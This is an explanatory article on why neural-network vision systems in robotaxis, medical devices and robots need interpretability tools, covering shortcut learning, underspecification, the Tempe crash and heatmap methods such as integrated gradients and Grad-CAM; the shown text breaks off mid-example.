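# Why machines that see with neural networks need tools that show what happens inside them

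## Where do neural networks now do the seeing, and why can nobody simply read them?

Computer vision extracts information from images, such as which objects a photograph contains, where the edge of a road runs, or whether an X-ray shows a fracture. Since about 2012, most new systems have relied on artificial neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose numbers are learned from examples rather than set by a programmer. These networks now help to drive taxis, sort hospital scans and guide robot arms. Engineers can inspect every number in a network and still be unable to explain a particular error, such as why it missed a pedestrian.

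Researchers build visual interpretability tools to close that gap with pictures. A heatmap colours each part of an image by its estimated importance to the network's output. A feature visualization is an image that a computer synthesises to activate one chosen unit of the network as strongly as possible. Other tools display the concepts behind a decision. The argument for these tools usually starts from how widely the networks are used. For instance, in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025) trace the growth of the research to demand from safety-critical uses such as driving and medical diagnosis, where they think opaque decisions carry ethical and safety risks. Judging that argument requires knowing roughly how the networks process an image, because this processing is what makes them hard to read.

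### Pixels and hand-written features

A computer receives an image as a grid of numbers. A colour photograph 224 pixels wide and 224 pixels high has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, or 150,528 in all. No single number shows whether the photograph contains a bicycle or a tumour. If the bicycle moves ten pixels to the left, or a cloud crosses the sun, many of the numbers change, so a program cannot recognise a bicycle by looking up its pixel values in a table.

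Before 2012, engineers mostly dealt with this by writing feature detectors by hand. A feature is a property of the input that some part of the system responds to, such as an edge, fur or a wheel. An edge detector can be a three-by-three grid of numbers, with −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right. The program lays the grid over a patch of the image, multiplies each number by the brightness beneath it and adds up the products. If the left column covers a dark strip of brightness 10 and the right column covers a bright strip of brightness 200, the sum is 3 × (200 − 10) = 570. On an evenly lit blank wall, the sum is 0.

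Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs built a well-known pedestrian detector on this principle in 2005. Their program counted edges by direction in each small cell of the image and passed the counts to a classifier, which learned from examples which patterns of counts meant a person. But people had chosen the edge counts as the classifier's input, so an engineer investigating a missed pedestrian could inspect the counts and know what each one stood for.

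### One photograph through a convolutional network

A convolutional network keeps the small sliding grid, called a filter, but the numbers inside it, called weights, come from training instead of being written by hand. The program starts with random weights, runs a labelled photograph through the network and measures how far the output is from the correct label. A procedure called backpropagation then calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower that error, and the program adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. The program repeats this many times across the whole collection of training images. Filters that respond to edges develop in the first layer because they reduce the error, although nobody programs the network to look for edges.

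Take a photograph of a mountain bike and the network later known as AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered in the 2012 ImageNet competition. Its first layer has 96 filters, each 11 pixels wide, 11 high and three colours deep, so each holds 363 weights. At every stop on its way across the photograph a filter produces one number:

a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₆₃x₃₆₃ + b)

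Here the x's are the pixel values under the filter, the w's are its weights, and b is a constant also learned in training. The result a is an activation, the number a unit in the network produces for a given input. The first layer turns the photograph into 96 maps, each with 55 by 55 activations. One map might have high activations along the slanted tubes of the frame, and another might have them wherever green meets brown.

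The second layer's filters slide over those maps instead of the pixels, so they can respond to combinations of edges, such as a curve or a texture. Between some layers the network keeps only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood, which makes the exact position of the bicycle matter less. Each further layer draws on a wider stretch of the photograph, and by the fifth a unit may respond to something like a whole wheel. Three layers follow in which every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. The second of these produces a list of 4,096 activations that represents the photograph at that layer, called its embedding. The final layer converts the embedding into 1,000 scores, one for each category in the competition. If the network classifies the photograph correctly, "mountain bike" gets the highest score.

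Kunihiko Fukushima described an ancestor of the convolutional network in 1980, and American banks were using convolutional networks to read cheques in the 1990s. The advance in 2012 came from scale, with 1.2 million labelled training images and graphics processors fast enough to process them. AlexNet left the correct label out of its five best guesses on 15.3% of the test images, while the runner-up, which used hand-designed features, did so on 26.2%. Within a few years nearly every serious entrant had switched to convolutional networks.

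### The same photograph through a vision transformer

In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google showed that the transformer, a design from language processing, could match the best convolutional networks if it had enough training images. A vision transformer cuts the photograph of the bicycle into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. It multiplies the 768 numbers in each patch by a learned matrix to get the patch's embedding, then adds numbers that encode the patch's position.

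Then the patches exchange information, in a step called attention. From its embedding each patch computes three lists of numbers, a query, a key and a value. To update patch i, the network compares its query qᵢ with the key kⱼ of every patch j and turns the results into shares:

sᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

Here d is the length of the query. The shares for patch i add up to 1, and the patch receives the sum of all the values vⱼ, each multiplied by its share. A patch showing part of the front wheel can therefore use information from a patch showing the rear wheel in the very first layer, even though they are at opposite ends of the photograph. Another set of weights then processes each patch separately. The whole cycle runs twelve times in the smallest version that the Google team described. An extra embedding that belongs to no patch gathers information along the way, and the classifier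 uses it to predict the category.

After several layers of mixing, the embedding at the front wheel's position also contains information from all the other positions, so someone inspecting the network can't read it as a description of the wheel alone.

### From naming objects to choosing actions

Labelling a million photographs by hand is slow, and the labels cover only the categories people thought to include. In 2021 Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model called CLIP on 400 million images paired with text from the internet. One network converted each image into a vector, another did the same for the text, and training moved the vectors of matching pairs closer together and those of mismatched pairs apart. CLIP could then sort images into categories without labelled examples of those categories. Developers later connected similar image networks to language models to make vision-language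 models, which answer questions about pictures.

Neural networks have also taken on more of the driving. A traditional self-driving car has a perception module, which works out what is around the car, and a planner, which decides what to do about it. The perception module gives the planner a list of objects with their positions and speeds, which an engineer can check. End-to-end driving does not need this list. In 2016 engineers at NVIDIA trained a convolutional network to turn images from a front camera directly into steering commands, and in early 2024 Tesla announced that a single network, trained on video clips, had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for driving in cities.

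Robotics made the same shift with vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) describes how these models are usually built. Developers start with a vision-language model, whose vocabulary consists of tokens, meaning words and fragments of words. They reassign some tokens that the model rarely uses to stand for movements. Then they train the model to imitate recordings of robots under expert control, until it responds to "put the seal on the plate" with a string of movement tokens. Google's RT-2 and the openly available OpenVLA both work this way.

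Older robots rely on explicit equations for how an arm moves, and Häon and colleagues concede that methods for interpreting the new models fall far short of that. One of their measurements suggests why. For units throughout OpenVLA and a second model, π0, they listed the tokens each unit's output most favours and counted how many were movement tokens. Movement tokens were most common in the last layer but made up at least a few percent of those listed in every layer. So neither network seems to have a point where recognising the scene stops and choosing the movement begins, or an obvious place to look for a list of objects.

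### How far they have spread

The clearest figures are for Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet. Its service reached 14 cities on 2 September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). According to the state regulator's data, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, about 51,000 a day and its highest monthly total there so far (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). It had about 4,000 vehicles in October and aims to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Two recalls at the end of November covered 4,488 vehicles, which Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, takes to be every car it runs. These cars use laser scanners and radar as well as cameras, so they do not rely on image networks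 alone.

Far more cars have driver-assistance software, which a human is supposed to supervise. In October 2024, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into how Tesla's software performs in poor visibility. The investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

In medicine, the usual measure is the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) list of authorised AI-enabled devices. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 entries in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year before. By his count, the FDA authorised 6 devices in 2015, 114 in 2020 and 335 in 2025. Radiology accounts for 1,230 of the 1,614 entries, about three in four.

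That total comes from the FDA's list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, which the agency says is not comprehensive because it picks out devices mainly by the AI-related terms in their public summaries. The list also mixes very different products, including programs that flag possible strokes on brain scans, MRI scanners with image-reconstruction software, and an Apple feature that warns of high blood pressure without examining any image. Authorisation doesn't show how much hospitals use a device or whether it helps patients. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices authorised by 5 December 2025 to registered prospective trials, and found that only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital.

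The figures for robots are the hardest to interpret, because an industrial robot can be an arm that repeats one programmed path without a camera. American firms installed 38,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before, according to preliminary numbers in the International Federation of Robotics' *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026). Of these robots, 13,500 went to the car industry, which has long used such arms. The case for concern about robots rests more on how they are likely to be used in future. Häon and colleagues expect developers to put general-purpose robots into unfamiliar surroundings and count on them to behave well from the start, whereas factories test a machine on one task before they rely on it.

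### Why open code does not help

OpenVLA's program and weights are both public. The program is quite readable, but it only lists which numbers to multiply by which matrix, and in what order. It would look much the same if the model had trained on a different task or had not trained at all. OpenVLA's ability to pick up a cup is stored in its 7 billion weights, which would take a person about 220 years to read at one per second, day and night.

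Size is only part of what makes a neural network hard to read, since people can work with very large databases as long as the columns have names. A line of hand-written driving code might make the car brake when the distance ahead falls below 30 metres, and a reader can tell from that line what the car will do and when. A weight of 0.0137 in a network's twelfth layer cannot be read this way, because its effect depends on the activation it multiplies, which depends in turn on the image and on all the weights in earlier layers.

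Perhaps one should read units instead of weights, since there are far fewer of them. Sometimes this works. Häon and colleagues observe that single units in many large models line up with recognisable concepts, and they used this in an intervention, a test that changes something inside the network and watches the effect. They raised the activations of units they had linked to words for "fast" and, separately, of units linked to words for "slow". With the "fast" units raised, a simulated robot arm moved about 28% farther on average. The effect varied widely between settings, from negligible to large, but the average would be hard to explain if the labels meant nothing.

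Many units don't fit any such label. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues described a unit in an image network that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. An engineer who labelled it "cat" could mistake its response to a car for evidence of a cat. Researchers attribute units like this to superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units. A single feature may also be spread across many units, none of which looks interesting alone.

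Research on understanding these networks has progressed unevenly. Wan and colleagues write a recognition network as ŷ = g(f(x)), where f, the long main part, converts the image x into a set of features, and g, the short last part, converts those features into a predicted label ŷ. They find that most studies examine g and the features it receives. Work on f is at an early stage and mainly covers its top layers, where the units are most likely to correspond to something people can name.

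### What a screen in the car can and cannot show

Passengers in a robotaxi can watch a screen that shows the surrounding cars, cyclists and pedestrians as simple shapes. The screen displays what the system has detected, not the reasoning behind it.

The second of the November recalls concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police officers signalled to them by hand. Suppose that in one such case the screen had correctly drawn the officer as a person standing in the road. A passenger would know that the system had detected somebody, but not whether any part of the network had responded to the raised hand or, if so, whether the planner had given more weight to something else. Finding out would require a tool that shows internal processing, for example by measuring how the decision changes when an engineer erases the hand from the recorded video.

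The screen may be even less informative in an end-to-end system. Developers can add a branch to the network that outputs objects to draw on the screen while another branch steers, but the steering doesn't necessarily use what the first branch detects. Medical software has the same problem, because a box around a suspected tumour doesn't establish that the software based its finding on the tissue inside the box.

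Wan and colleagues sort the tools that aim to explain a network's processing into two families. Post-hoc tools, such as heatmaps and feature visualizations, analyse a network after training without changing it. Self-interpretable designs build the explanation into the network, for instance by making every decision pass through a concept layer, whose units stand for named concepts. Belonging to either family doesn't guarantee that a tool's explanations are faithful, meaning that they describe what actually produced the output.

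### The argument in four steps

Set out in full, the case for visual interpretability tools runs like this:

1. People rely more and more on neural networks to see for machines, and to act on what they see.
2. These networks fail in ways that people cannot detect or explain from the outside.
3. Visual interpretability tools can reveal such failures and their causes.
4. Engineers, users and regulators can act on what the tools reveal.

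The conclusion that the tools grow more important as the networks spread depends on all four premises. Advocates tend to dwell on the first two, which show that explanations are needed. That need does not make any particular explanation true, and if a tool misleads the people who use it, wider reliance on networks makes the tool more dangerous. Wan and colleagues note that different kinds of explanation can raise or lower people's trust.

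The robotaxi figures are good evidence that reliance is growing, and the medical figures are decent evidence, with the reservations above. The claim about hidden failures is less straightforward, as Waymo's trouble with roadworks illustrates. In June 2026 the company recalled 3,871 of its driving systems because the software could let a car enter a closed construction zone on a freeway (NHTSA, 2026). The behaviour was visible, but its cause was less clear. Waymo's description of the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two causes, joined by "and/or": the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, or it did not recognise the construction zone. The first is a planning fault and the second a perception fault, and they need different repairs. The "and/or" may only reflect that the form covers several incidents with several causes, and Waymo's engineers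 may well know more than they filed, but an outsider cannot tell from the form which fault caused which incident.

The problem came back in the autumn. Waymo counted eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury. California barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Rivers reports that Waymo's remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways altogether, which it could do without seeing inside the network. The argument's last two steps would have to show that seeing inside would have led to a narrower repair, and sooner.

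## Why is it not enough to measure how often the network is right?

Developers usually check a network by holding back some of the labelled images, training on the rest, and counting how many of the held-back images it classifies correctly. This count catches many faults, but a network can score highly for a reason that has little to do with the task. The argument's second premise would fail if the count caught every serious fault, because people could then detect the failures without looking inside the network.

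### A network that reads the hospital's marker

Suppose a collection contains 500 chest X-rays from hospital A, where 400 of the patients are ill, and 500 from hospital B, where 50 are ill. Only hospital A's technicians place a small metal marker in the corner of every image. A network could ignore the lungs and answer "ill" when the marker is present and "not ill" when it is absent. It would be right about 400 patients at hospital A and 450 at hospital B, which is 85% of the 1,000 patients.

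Testing the network on held-back images does not expose the problem, because those images come from the same two hospitals and the marker predicts illness in them just as well. A third hospital then buys the software. Half of its patients are ill and nobody there uses the marker, so the network always answers "healthy" and is right 50% of the time.

A developer who relies on the test could even choose the wrong network. A network that did examine the lungs and was right about 80% of patients at every hospital would score five points lower than the one that reads the marker.

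Researchers call a cue a shortcut if, like the marker, it predicts the right answer in the training data but not in the world. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues argued in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) that many apparently separate problems with neural networks arise because the networks rely on shortcuts.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

The example simplifies a real case, reported in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). The researchers collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. The researchers trained a convolutional network on images from the NIH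 and Mount Sinai, then tested it on new patients from all three sources.

AUC is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The network's AUC was 0.931 on new patients from the two training hospitals and 0.815 on patients in Indiana.

Differences in the hospitals' pneumonia rates help to explain the gap. A rule that ignored the images and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate had an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test set. When the researchers tested the network on each training hospital separately, so that telling the hospitals apart was no help, its AUC fell to 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

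Zech and colleagues then deliberately varied the pneumonia rates. Each new training set had 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network did about equally well on new patients from those hospitals (0.739) and in Indiana (0.732). When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the score in Indiana fell to 0.641 but the score at the training hospitals rose to 0.899, so a developer with no data from other hospitals would have chosen the second network.

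A separate network, trained only to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, was right for more than 99.9% of the images from the NIH and Mount Sinai. Heatmaps highlighted the metal tokens that technicians place beside patients, but cropping out the tokens would not have hidden the source, because many other parts of the image also revealed it. In a sample of NIH images, an average of about 36 of the 49 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence. Another network distinguished X-rays from Mount Sinai's emergency department from those taken in its wards without error. The emergency department and the wards used scanners from different manufacturers, and the researchers noticed the visible differences between their images only when they looked through them by hand.

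The study has limits. Networks trained at a single hospital did not do significantly worse in Indiana than at the hospital where they were trained, and Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the scores there are imprecise. Mount Sinai's labels also counted possible pneumonia more liberally, which may explain part of its high pneumonia rate. But the experiment with altered pneumonia rates is hard to explain unless the network was using the hospital as a cue.

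### Shortcuts in newer and larger models

Zech and colleagues used a network with about 7 million weights, which is small by current standards. A later study of COVID-19 detectors found similar faults. One might hope that much larger models, trained on far more varied images, would not have these faults.

Pathology, the study of tissue under a microscope, is a close comparison. Its foundation models are large networks trained on huge collections of slides and then adapted to particular tasks. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (De Jong and colleagues, 2025) examined ten of them, checking whether the 50 images with embeddings most similar to a given image's tended to share its cancer type or its medical centre. Cancer type dominated in only one model. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reported that a classifier could predict the medical centre from the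 embeddings of all but one model with 93–99% accuracy, and that the models' errors could be traced to look-alike images from the same centre.

Researchers have since found ways to weaken this shortcut. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that extra training made every model tested less sensitive to the medical centre, while the models lost little of their ability to separate the classes. Their scores tended to converge at around 0.9 on an index where 1 would be full robustness.

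Some shortcuts are invisible to people. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) found that large image networks treat photographs as similar partly because the same kind of camera took them or the same software compressed them. A follow-up, *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026), attributes this to the training data. For instance, photographs of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land, so traces of the lens help to predict the subject.

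To test the explanation, Stojnić and colleagues gave each ImageNet category its own JPEG compression setting and varied how often the training images followed this scheme. The more often they did, the better the network did on test images compressed by the same scheme. Once the link between category and compression was strong, the network also did increasingly worse on ordinary test images. They also tested how well a simple classifier could read the compression setting from the activations at each stage. Reading it became harder in the later layers of a network trained on the original images, as if the network were discarding the information, but kept getting easier in the network trained with a strong link.

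This result supports looking inside the network, since the activations held evidence that did not appear in the ordinary score. It less clearly supports visual tools, because a classifier found that evidence, and a heatmap might have shown nothing that a person could recognise as compression.

The weaknesses of vision-language models are better known. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a test on images that contained an object's usual surroundings, or some cue associated with it, but not the object. The baseline model reported the missing object in 56–65% of cases. Further training to suppress such associations cut this to roughly 12–23%. Less is known about robots, where research on shortcuts began only recently, according to *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation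 Models* (2026).

### Equal scores, different networks

In the hospital example, using the shortcut improves the network's performance on the training data. In other cases, the shortcut works only as well as the intended method. If every cow in a collection of photographs stands on grass, and no other animal does, a network can do equally well by detecting cows or by detecting grass. Training might produce either kind of network, and a test on photographs from the same collection could not show which method the network had learned.

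D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many networks with about the same test score. This is a problem when those networks behave differently on other data. To measure the effect, they trained a standard convolutional network, ResNet-50, on ImageNet 50 times. They changed only the random seed, the number that determines the random parts of training, such as the starting weights.

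The 50 networks were right on an average of 75.9% of the ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. When the images were heavily pixelated, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, about twenty times as large. A network's score on the ordinary images was almost no help in predicting its score on the pixelated ones. On photographs of objects in unusual settings and positions, two of the networks typically disagreed on about 51% of the images, compared with about 25% for ordinary photographs of the same categories.

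The researchers found the same pattern in software for detecting diabetic eye disease. They trained ten networks that differed only in the random starting point of the last stage of training, then tested them on images from a type of camera that was new to all of them. The networks' scores varied more on this camera than on the standard test. For two of the networks, the stated probability of disease matched the actual rate about equally well on every familiar camera, but one network did markedly better than the other on the new camera, so a clinic using that camera could get the better or the worse one by chance.

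Underspecification also limits how far an explanation applies. D'Amour and colleagues found that changing the random seed can lead a network to rely on different shortcuts, so an engineer who has established which cues one network uses can't assume that its retrained replacement uses the same ones.

### How many miles without a death?

Rare failures raise a problem of arithmetic, which applies even when the test conditions match the real ones perfectly. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others. The probability that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this equal to 5%:

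(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

By the rule of three, if a network makes no mistakes in n trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. A network that makes no mistakes on 1,000 X-rays could therefore still be wrong on as many as 3 in every 1,000. The bound is the failure rate p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, and it comes to about 3/n because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p.

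*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Road crashes in America were killing 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its cars did no worse, a company would have to drive them 3 / 0.0000000109 miles, or about 275 million, without a death. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. If their true rate were 1.09, estimating it to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

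Fleets have grown since then. Waymo's roughly 4,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in under four months at the same round-the-clock pace, although no real taxi service could keep that up. Less severe events also take much less driving to measure. There were 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 3.9 million miles without one would be enough, and robotaxi companies now have records long enough for such comparisons. But companies keep changing their software. Strictly speaking, a clean record applies only to the version that was driving, and how far it applies to the next version is a matter of judgement.

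### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Even if none of those trips had involved a death, the death rate could still have been as high as one in roughly 17,000 trips, according to the rule of three.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's own records. The timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) runs as follows, slightly simplified:

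| Seconds before impact | Label given to the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
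| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal based on its label. It normally gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane, and it gave an object labelled "other" no goal. Whenever the woman's label changed, the software treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier positions, which together would have shown her crossing the road. It then usually predicted that she would stand still or, if the label lasted a little longer, that she would travel along the lane.

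At 1.5 seconds before impact the car planned to steer around her, but by 1.2 seconds it no longer could. Most of what went wrong after that had little to do with perception. To avoid reacting to false alarms, Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before braking in an emergency. After that second, the car still did not brake hard, because braking could no longer prevent the collision and Uber did not allow emergency braking just to reduce the impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking while Uber's own system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that built-in braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

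The human operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. It named her inattention as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators, the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did, and Arizona's light oversight.

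The machine in Tempe failed to recognise a person, and people sometimes cite the case as an example of that failure, but Uber's engineers could repair the path prediction without finding out why the label kept changing. They made the software keep an object's earlier positions after its label changed and allow for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. In Uber's simulation, the revised software identified the woman 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time, but it also included other changes, so the simulation doesn't show how much each change helped.

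The investigators could follow all this because the system recorded its labels and predicted paths in readable words and numbers. Their report gives the sequence of labels but not what in the sensor data produced each one. A tool for looking inside the classifier might have shown this. Such a tool would matter more for an end-to-end system, which may have no labels like these to record.

### What a test does establish

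According to D'Amour and colleagues, an ordinary test on held-back images gives a guarantee about a network's overall performance, but only on future data from the same source. Suppose a hospital tests a network on 1,000 of its own patients, chosen at random, and it is right about 900 of them. Its accuracy on that hospital's patients is then very likely between 88% and 92%, whether it relies on the lungs or the marker. The estimate holds as long as the patients, the scanners and the staff's habits stay much the same.

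Testers can also search for flaws deliberately by trying the network at other hospitals, scoring it separately for each type of camera, or covering the marker to see whether the answer changes. Zech and colleagues got their main result by testing in Indiana and varying the pneumonia rates, and they recommend testing at a variety of outside hospitals.

Such tests can still miss a shortcut that works at every hospital. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, and the tube shows up on later X-rays. Zech and colleagues point out that a network might learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. It could score well at many hospitals yet miss untreated patients in the emergency department. Testing it only on patients without tubes would reveal the fault, but someone has to suspect the tube first. A picture showing that the network responds to tubes could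 raise that suspicion, and the test could then confirm or dismiss it.

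## How does a heatmap show which part of an image mattered?

An engineer who suspects that an X-ray network is responding to chest tubes would probably start with a heatmap. Heatmap software takes one image and one output of the network, such as the score for "collapsed lung". It gives each part of the image a number for how much it contributed to that output, then shows the numbers as colours. There are many ways to calculate the numbers, and they can produce quite different heatmaps for the same image because they define what matters differently.

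### Covering parts of the image

The most direct approach is to hide part of the image and see whether the score falls. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and ran their network again at each position. If S(x) is the score for the original image x, then:

importance of a region = S(x) − S(x with the region covered)

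In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face with the square sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian", and the network's best guess became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest activations in the fifth layer came from lettering on the bodywork, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. So part of an image can activate a network strongly without much effect on the answer.

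This method, called occlusion, is an intervention, and anyone who can submit images and read the scores can use it. But it is slow, because a square 16 pixels wide that moves 8 pixels at a time needs 729 runs to cover a 224-by-224-pixel image. Other methods hide many parts at once. RISE applies random masks, often thousands of them, and gives each pixel the average score of the masked images in which it stayed visible. LIME divides the image into small patches, hides random sets of them and fits a simple formula in which each patch raises or lowers the score by a fixed amount.

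Covering part of an image with a grey square may lower the score simply because the network never saw anything like the altered picture in training, as Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) point out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Covering one region at a time can also miss a cue that appears in several places, such as the traces of the hospital in Zech and colleagues' X-rays.

### Gradients

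Backpropagation, the procedure used in training, is much faster. With the weights held fixed, it can calculate how the score for a class would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied this to ImageNet classifiers. If a score were just a weighted sum of pixel values, they reasoned, the weights would show how much each pixel counted. A real network is more complicated, but close to any particular image x₀ it behaves roughly like a weighted sum:

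S(x) ≈ S(x₀) + Σᵢ wᵢ(xᵢ − x₀ᵢ), where wᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ at x₀

The w's are the gradient of the class score with respect to the image's pixels. Each pixel has three of them, one per colour, and the heatmap shows the largest absolute value. One backward pass through the network produces the whole map. Simonyan and colleagues' network was trained only on category labels, but its maps located objects well enough for the team to enter ImageNet's 2013 localisation contest. Their error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which had the advantage of training on object locations.

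Gradient maps are often speckled. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still teaches them but describes them as noisy. A variant called SmoothGrad reduces the speckling by averaging the maps from many slightly altered copies of the image. Averaging helps less with a second problem, which Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate with the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). As x rises from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. Suppose x measures how clearly a bicycle's wheel shows in the photograph. At x = 2, making the wheel slightly clearer or fainter would not change the output, so the gradient is 0 and the heatmap leaves the wheel blank, even though the output would be 0 without the wheel.

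### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy was to average the gradient over a series of images instead of taking it at one. The series starts at a baseline x′, usually a black image, and brightens in a straight line to the real one:

contribution of pixel i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the wheel example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path to x = 2 and 0 over the second half. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a contribution of 1, which is exactly the change in the output. For a whole image, the contributions of all the pixels likewise add up to S(x) − S(x′). Software approximates the integral with 20 to 300 steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check the total and add steps if it doesn't match this difference.

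The choice of baseline affects the heatmap. Because the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, a pixel that is black in the real image gets a contribution of 0 from a black baseline, however the network uses it. The air around a collapsed lung looks dark on an X-ray, so the heatmap could leave the most informative region nearly blank. Random noise can also serve as the baseline and would generally give a different heatmap.

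Making the contributions add up to the output doesn't settle how to divide it among the inputs, either. Suppose a network outputs the smaller of two inputs, the first rising from 0 to 1 and the second from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients assign the whole output of 1 to the first input because it limits the result. A method from economics averages over every order in which the inputs could change and assigns half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of these answers seems somewhat subjective.

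They argued that integrated gradients was the only method of its type to treat interchangeable inputs equally. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note that other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they supply sets of conditions that only integrated gradients satisfies. Any smooth path from the baseline to the image gives contributions that add up to the right total, and papers such as *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) explore alternatives to the straight line.

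### Grad-CAM, with an example

Grad-CAM takes gradients with respect to activations deep inside the network instead of pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, chose the last convolutional layer, where units tend to respond to things like parts of objects but still correspond to positions in the image. Each filter in that layer produces a grid of activations called a feature map. Write Aᵏ for the k-th feature map, and S for the score of the class in question. The method first gives each feature map a weight, which is the average gradient over its Z positions:

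αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

It then adds up the weighted feature maps and replaces any negative result with 0:

heatmap = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Suppose the class is "mountain bike" and the layer has only two feature maps, each 2 by 2. The first responds to spoked wheels and has a weight of 0.5. The second responds to engines and has a weight of −0.5, since an engine lowers the score for "mountain bike". With a semicolon between the top and bottom rows, the calculation is:

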